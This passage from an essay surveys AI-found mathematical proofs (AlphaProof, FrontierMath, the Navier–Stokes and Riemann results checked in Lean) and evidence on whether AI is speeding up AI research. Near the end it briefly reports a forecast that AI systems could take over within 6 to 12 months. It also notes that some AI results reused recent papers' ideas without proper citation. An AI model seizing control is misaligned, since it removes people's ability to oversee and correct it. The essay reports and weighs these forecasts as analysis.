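*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned through practice which proof steps to propose. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements to practise on. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data, which made AlphaProof more likely to propose similar steps. Mistranslated problems did little harm at this stage, because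 Lean can check a proof of any formal statement, whether or not it matches the original problem.

Practice helps so much because the chances of choosing correctly at each step multiply over a proof. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible proposals at each step and only one that works. A model that guesses at random, much like the searcher in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, gets the whole proof right once in 10²⁰ attempts. If practice raises the chance of the right proposal at each step to 50%, the model succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 80%, it succeeds about once in 87.

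AlphaProof can also practise on a single hard problem by generating variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and training on them until it can solve the original. Lean's check rules out invalid steps, but it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* overstates what the check does when it claims that it eliminates hallucination completely.

### From the Olympiad to research problems

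The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours to solve six problems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six, scoring 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them.

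A year later, general language models solved five of the six problems within the time limit, reading the questions and writing the proofs in ordinary English. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth. Two of its developers discussed this with Scientific American, which presented it as progress against hallucination, because the model did not invent a proof. The results have different standing, depending on who marked them:

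| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Solved | Who marked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | formal | 4 of 6 | two mathematicians, at Google DeepMind's request |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | English | 5 of 6 | the Olympiad's coordinators |
| 2025 | an experimental OpenAI model | English | 5 of 6 | former medallists, at OpenAI's request |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 | nobody officially; Lean checked the proofs |

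Only Gemini Deep Think's result is official, but official marking matters less for a system like Aristotle because anyone with Lean can recheck its proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists similar systems that attempted the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in Lean, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

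Contest problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath to test harder mathematics. When Epoch opened Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a model scoring 5% would still have solved only about 9% of the rest. A more important limitation is that most FrontierMath problems require only a final answer, which can be marked automatically. A model can reach the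 right answer by an argument with gaps, so a high score doesn't show that it can write a proof.

### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on open problems and required complete proofs. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. From the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours to prove or refute it in Lean.

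Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that only one of five models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved any problems. It solved two, or 3% of the set, refuting one for $218 and proving the other for $247. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but these do not count towards its score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the three was Erdős's problem 1, which concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Repeated doubling gives one such set, {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never be much smaller than doubling makes it. More exactly, he thought there was a fixed fraction c such that every such set of n numbers has a member larger than c · 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra refuted this in two of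 four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

The score is low partly because everything had to be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model might therefore find an argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it.

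Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by both people and machines. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release earlier that month of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The release is a list of successes, so it doesn't give a success rate to compare with Epoch's 3%. Epoch's figure is a better guide to how a model will do on a problem that somebody else has picked, at least at that price.

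Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

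### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known result of September 2026 concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u·∇)u can make the motion intensify itself, while ν∆u smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution.

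OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices.

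The official problem allows an outside force, so this counts as a solution, but the case with no outside force (f = 0) remains open. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also close to a solution, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. Still, a rumour that a problem has been solved helps a lab decide where to use its computing power.

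Mathematicians generally accept the result because the Lean version compiles. But a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof and the 166-page paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the proof in the paper.

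The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports this statement and also that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on 20 November that claims a breakdown with no outside force. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result.

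### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of a certain function, and it determines how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to a more elementary statement. For every whole number n from 1 upwards, let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

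σ(n) ≤ H + e^H · ln H

for every n. When n is 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.32.

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted.

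They also had to rule out hidden assumptions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires a proof to use only Lean's three standard axioms, since otherwise somebody could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on these axioms. The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

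Lean itself might have a flaw, and Epoch AI says it surely contains bugs. Two of the checkers therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

Checking is the strongest of the four abilities if a formal proof exists, but it remains slow without one. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review.

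### Translating the question and the proof

AI systems have become much better at formalising proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that people at OpenAI helped to formalise the model's arguments for the ten results of August 2026. A month later, GPT-6 Astra completed the formalisation and verification for Navier–Stokes in 17 hours.

A mistake in translating a proof usually stops the code from compiling, but a mistake in translating the question may go unnoticed. Erdős's first problem is to determine whether one fraction c works for every set. If a translator instead writes that for every set there is some c that works, the claim becomes trivial, because you can look at the set first and then choose a tiny c, and Lean would accept a proof of it within seconds.

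So people still check the formal statements. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing public library and had AI formalise the other 18, each of which Bloom then reviewed. Checking is usually manageable because a statement may take a few lines even when its proof takes millions.

Checking that a formal statement matches the original question can be harder when the question needs elaborate definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand"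 the accompanying 1,147-page text, which OpenAI had not yet shared publicly. They relied on Lean to verify the proof and used their own judgement to decide whether it answered the right question.

### Choosing worthwhile questions

There is much less evidence that machines can choose good questions. Erdős posed the problems in Epoch's set, and Bloom selected them. The Clay Institute chose the Millennium problems, and OpenAI's staff chose to focus on Navier–Stokes after their agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

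Machines choose smaller questions when working towards a proof. AlphaProof picks variants of a problem to practise on, and any system that writes a long proof has to decide which intermediate results to aim for. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the overall approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But there is an obvious way to judge an intermediate result, by whether it helps prove the theorem.

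No similar test exists for whole problems. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom writes that mathematical tastes differ widely, even among the people who chose the problems. A developer could train a model on mathematicians' preferences, or on which papers they cite, but these are much weaker signals than a Lean proof check. They also reward agreement with current taste, even though some of the best questions were unfashionable when first asked.

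Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and that this understanding was the point of the problem. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered the mathematics around his own proof. These are fair complaints about what the proofs add to human knowledge, but they don't count against the systems' ability to find proofs, and AI self-improvement doesn't require a machine to explain its designs to anyone.

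### What this means for logic-based AI

Computers can now discuss mathematical problems, as Trenchard More wanted in 2006, and both supporters and critics of logic-based AI can claim some of the credit.

Supporters can point out that mathematicians trust these results only because a program for explicit inference has checked every line. Language models are too unreliable to trust without checking, and Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, present formal proof as a remedy. Combining explicit inference with rules of thumb also goes back to the Logic Theorist, though its programmers had to write the rules of thumb that modern systems learn.

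Critics can answer that the learned part makes the difference. Logicians had strict rules and fast computers for decades without automatically proving anything like the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also seems to have become less important to the search. AlphaProof looked for its proofs inside Lean, but GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof only after OpenAI's agents had settled the problem. This is closer to Good's picture of a neural network with an ordinary computer attached. The critics seem to me to have the better case on how machines find proofs, and the supporters on why anyone should believe those proofs.

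Some logicians had hoped that proof assistants would do more than certify results. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and eight other mathematicians and computer scientists, including the logician Yuri Matiyasevich, describes a striking gap between how textbooks define a proof and how mathematicians use one. It suggests that proof assistants could reconcile precision with intuition. The proofs of 2026 are precise but do not yet give readers that intuition.

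The results also weaken Bringsjord's argument that success at chess shows little about creative work, for which nobody knows a complete algorithm. Mathematics has no such algorithm either, since Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. Yet machines have begun to settle questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. Bringsjord could still maintain that people are hypercomputers, since nothing these systems did was beyond a Turing machine.

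In principle, a much simpler program could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by listing every possible Lean proof in order of length and stopping at the first one that worked. But if each of 17 million lines offered only two choices, the number of candidates would have more than five million digits. The learned systems belong to the same computational class as this program, but they finish in a practical amount of time.

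Height in a hierarchy of logics is an equally poor measure of this kind of ability. Lagarias's version of the Riemann hypothesis has the same form as Fermat's last theorem, so if it is true, Turing's trick gives it an equally unconvincing proof at stage ω + 1. The Lean proof is convincing because it uses axioms that mathematicians accept for other reasons.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems still limit these systems, because better search cannot find Lean proofs of statements that Lean's axioms leave undecided. A future system might propose new axioms that settle some of these statements. Lean could check what follows from the new axioms, but not whether they are true.

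## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Proving theorems contributes to an intelligence explosion only if it helps machines build better machines. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their models help with AI research, and outside researchers began to check those figures.

A good measure has to track the ability to produce better AI, since a machine can excel at other tasks without improving its successors. It has to show whether each gain makes the next one come faster, because steady progress would not amount to an intelligence explosion. It also has to separate AI's contribution from the effect of more money and chips, since a company that triples its computing power will usually progress faster whether or not its models help.

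### Formal reasoning and general intelligence

Scores in mathematics do badly on all three counts. A system can prove hard theorems without being good at deciding which training experiment to run next. A test with a fixed set of problems also has a maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so its successor can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. And a lab can often get better results by spending more, as OpenAI did when it put about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. Alexander's ordinals have no highest value, but they don't account for time, so a successor would rank the same whether it took a week or a century to develop.

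Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much more general measure in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that pays out a limited total reward. The terms mean the following:

- π (pi) is a rule that chooses the agent's next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
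- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose three environments have programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simplest, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the last gets 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.1125, from them. Mastering the last one would add only 1/1024, or about 0.001.

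This definition largely meets Dennett's complaint that measures of intelligence are too human-centred. But no program can compute K for every environment, so people can only approximate the score. The score is also a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. A program that simulates an AI laboratory would surely need more than 1,000 bits, so its weight would be below 10^−300. An agent could go from useless to brilliant at AI research with almost no change in its score, unless the same ability helped it in simpler environments.

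### How much of the work AI does

A more direct approach is to look at what AI does inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. The estimate rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which describes Claude-led work as work where people supervise only the general direction.

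Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in those models would distort the index. A more basic problem is that the share of work Claude does doesn't determine the pace of research. If research consists of tasks done one after another, and Claude does 26% of them instantly while the rest take as long as before, progress is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The pace wouldn't change if Claude did only tasks that nobody was waiting for, and it could rise much more if Claude also helped people with the other 74%.

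OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The agents' total includes unsuccessful work, such as a day spent failing to fix a bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

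OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Its agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers who run experiments each ran more in August than in any earlier month on record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort.

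In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and the chips allocated to experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the fall. This suggests that researchers had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run, so extra AI labour alone would not speed up research very much.

Other studies measure how AI affects productivity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, AI seemed to save time, but both estimates from the second trial were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from that trial.

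In July 2026 METR also estimated the gain at Anthropic from the company's report that its engineers now merge about eight times as much code a day. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, one simple economic model gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Another model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a gain of between 2.3 and 2.7. These estimates assume that each line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, but AI models may write longer programs.

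| Evidence | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|
| METR's second trial, returning developers | tasks take 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR's second trial, new developers | tasks take 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) |
| METR's survey of technical workers, spring 2026 | work is worth 1.4 to 2 times as much; speed is 3 times as high |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's code output | 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive |
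| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic's informal staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 times as productive |

The estimates tend to rise as the evidence gets weaker, although the later ones also concern better models. METR expected the answers about speed in the survey of technical workers to overstate the change in value, because people may use AI to do things quickly that they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR had also found that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

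### What the work is worth

Two studies tested agents on real research problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on other people's answers to their own questions. But the result fits OpenAI's finding that agents do much more coding than planning.

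The other study used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain takes people about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

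This is one of the better measures because the task is a small-scale version of building AI and the result includes a price. If METR repeated it with each new generation of models, it would also show whether each gain speeds up the next. Its main weakness is that people had already spent years' worth of effort on the program. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches is very useful in a fresh orchard but nearly useless in one that people have already picked.

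Some evidence suggests that models are also getting better at choosing experiments. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own models, and a better choice at one step does not guarantee a better project.

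### Trends in capability

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. METR's best-known measure of improvement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

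The choice of a 50% success rate makes a large difference. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), Kirgis argues that a model that fails half the time on six-hour tasks is essentially useless. If a project needs three such tasks in a row, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5³, or 12.5%. With an 80% success rate, the chance is about 51%. Kirgis therefore prefers the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

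By May 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has so few tasks that long that one or two extra successes can change the estimate substantially. Time horizons had therefore become an unreliable way to tell whether progress was speeding up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has not had this problem. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks and replace benchmarks that have become too easy. The best score was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. The last two scores imply a gain of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

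That steady slope is roughly what one would expect without any acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold. Together these make training 12 to 15 times as effective each year. According to the same paper, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in computing power. If an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by as much, the index would rise by 16 to 18 points a year. These figures are too rough to rule out a modest speedup from AI, but a large one should be visible.

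AI progress can also accelerate for other reasons. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that both time horizons and Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Coding agents such as Claude Code arrived only in 2025, so AI was probably not doing enough research to explain that change.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed its staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

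The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

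Earlier estimates had been lower or less certain. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. He had reason to be careful, because the estimated acceleration depended on where the trend was assumed to break. When Anthropic fitted a trend to its index that spring, growth after the break was 1.9 times the earlier rate with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6.

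In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still did not report a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the data from released models alone. This may be why Epoch's public index still looks steady, though Epoch also tracks the best model from any company, and one company can speed up without making the frontier move faster.

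METR's report comes closer to passing all three tests than anything else published, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

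A doubling also doesn't show that each gain speeds up the next. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are successive attempts to measure much the same period with more models, so the increase between them isn't evidence that the pace rose. To see whether the pace keeps rising, METR would need comparable figures for several periods.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other direction, by asking how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In their basic model this requires three numbers to multiply to more than 1:

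1. How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. This is the returns parameter r, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. How much research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch's index. Nobody has measured this.
3. How many points the index rises for a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency. They take this to be 6.5.

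The missing number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point on the index makes research 15% more productive, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient and raises the index by 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point.

To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI did not clearly benefit programmers, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. By the same arithmetic, each point leads to only 0.56 of another point, and the series adds up to about 2.3 points. The feedback more than doubles the original improvement and then dies out, like Yudkowsky's chain reaction below the critical level.

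Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was between 1.4 and 2, as in METR's survey of technical workers, each point brought 2% to 4%, and the feedback was between a seventh and a little over a quarter of the required strength. However, an average over two years can hide a recent change. If the total gain was fourfold and the first 12 points brought 6% each, the last four must have brought nearly 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

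In the model, an acceleration could also start and then stop. If AI can improve only some of the processes that training depends on, the others soon limit progress, which is the kind of bottleneck Aghion and colleagues warned about. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and less with new network designs, because testing a design requires training a network with it.

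It may be impossible to separate the effect of better algorithms cleanly from that of more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others finding that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of this, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until T also increases. An AI that discovered much better algorithms might then have little effect at first.

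*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the feedback in one "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

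### Has an explosion begun?

Part of the dispute in the autumn of 2026 was about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR says in its note that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for a process with no human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He was clearly right in the first sense, but METR found that people were still in charge of research at Anthropic and used AI mainly as an assistant.

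Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar appeal a week earlier, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. On 28 September Pachocki joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a paper with more than 20 authors. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* gives its title as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

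The paper mainly argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who develop the most advanced models, because a company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once. Years of progress might then take months or less. But InfoCom reports that the paper calls an explosion uncertain and says that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating research completely, or diminishing returns could prevent or stop it. The paper calls for governments to prepare because there may be little time to act once an explosion starts.

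The futurist Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. This gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found using the fourfold gain, but it overlaps with what their formula gives for gains of 1.4 to 2. The disagreement may therefore come largely from how much one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

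Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main arguments: that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. METR's report, which came out after his essay, weakens that last argument, at least for Anthropic, but doesn't address the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of progress costs more than the one before and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs do not settle the question without an estimate of how strongly better AI raises research effort.

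Several forecasters reacted strongly to METR's report. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. METR's conclusion seems too weak a basis for a forecast as specific as Christiano's, though he may have other reasons for it.

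### Why the leap in mathematics has not done more

Within fourteen months, models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's pace of improvement may have doubled, while the slope of Epoch's public index did not change. If formal reasoning directly drove AI research, one would expect a much larger speedup.

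The simplest explanation is that formal reasoning isn't enough, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the mathematics that current models are good at, because both have plenty of easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough. He expects AI research to improve as suddenly as mathematics did. The comparison works for some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, where an agent can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. It works less well for new training methods. Lean can check many failed proofs with little computing power, but an idea about training may fail only at full scale, after a run that uses a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

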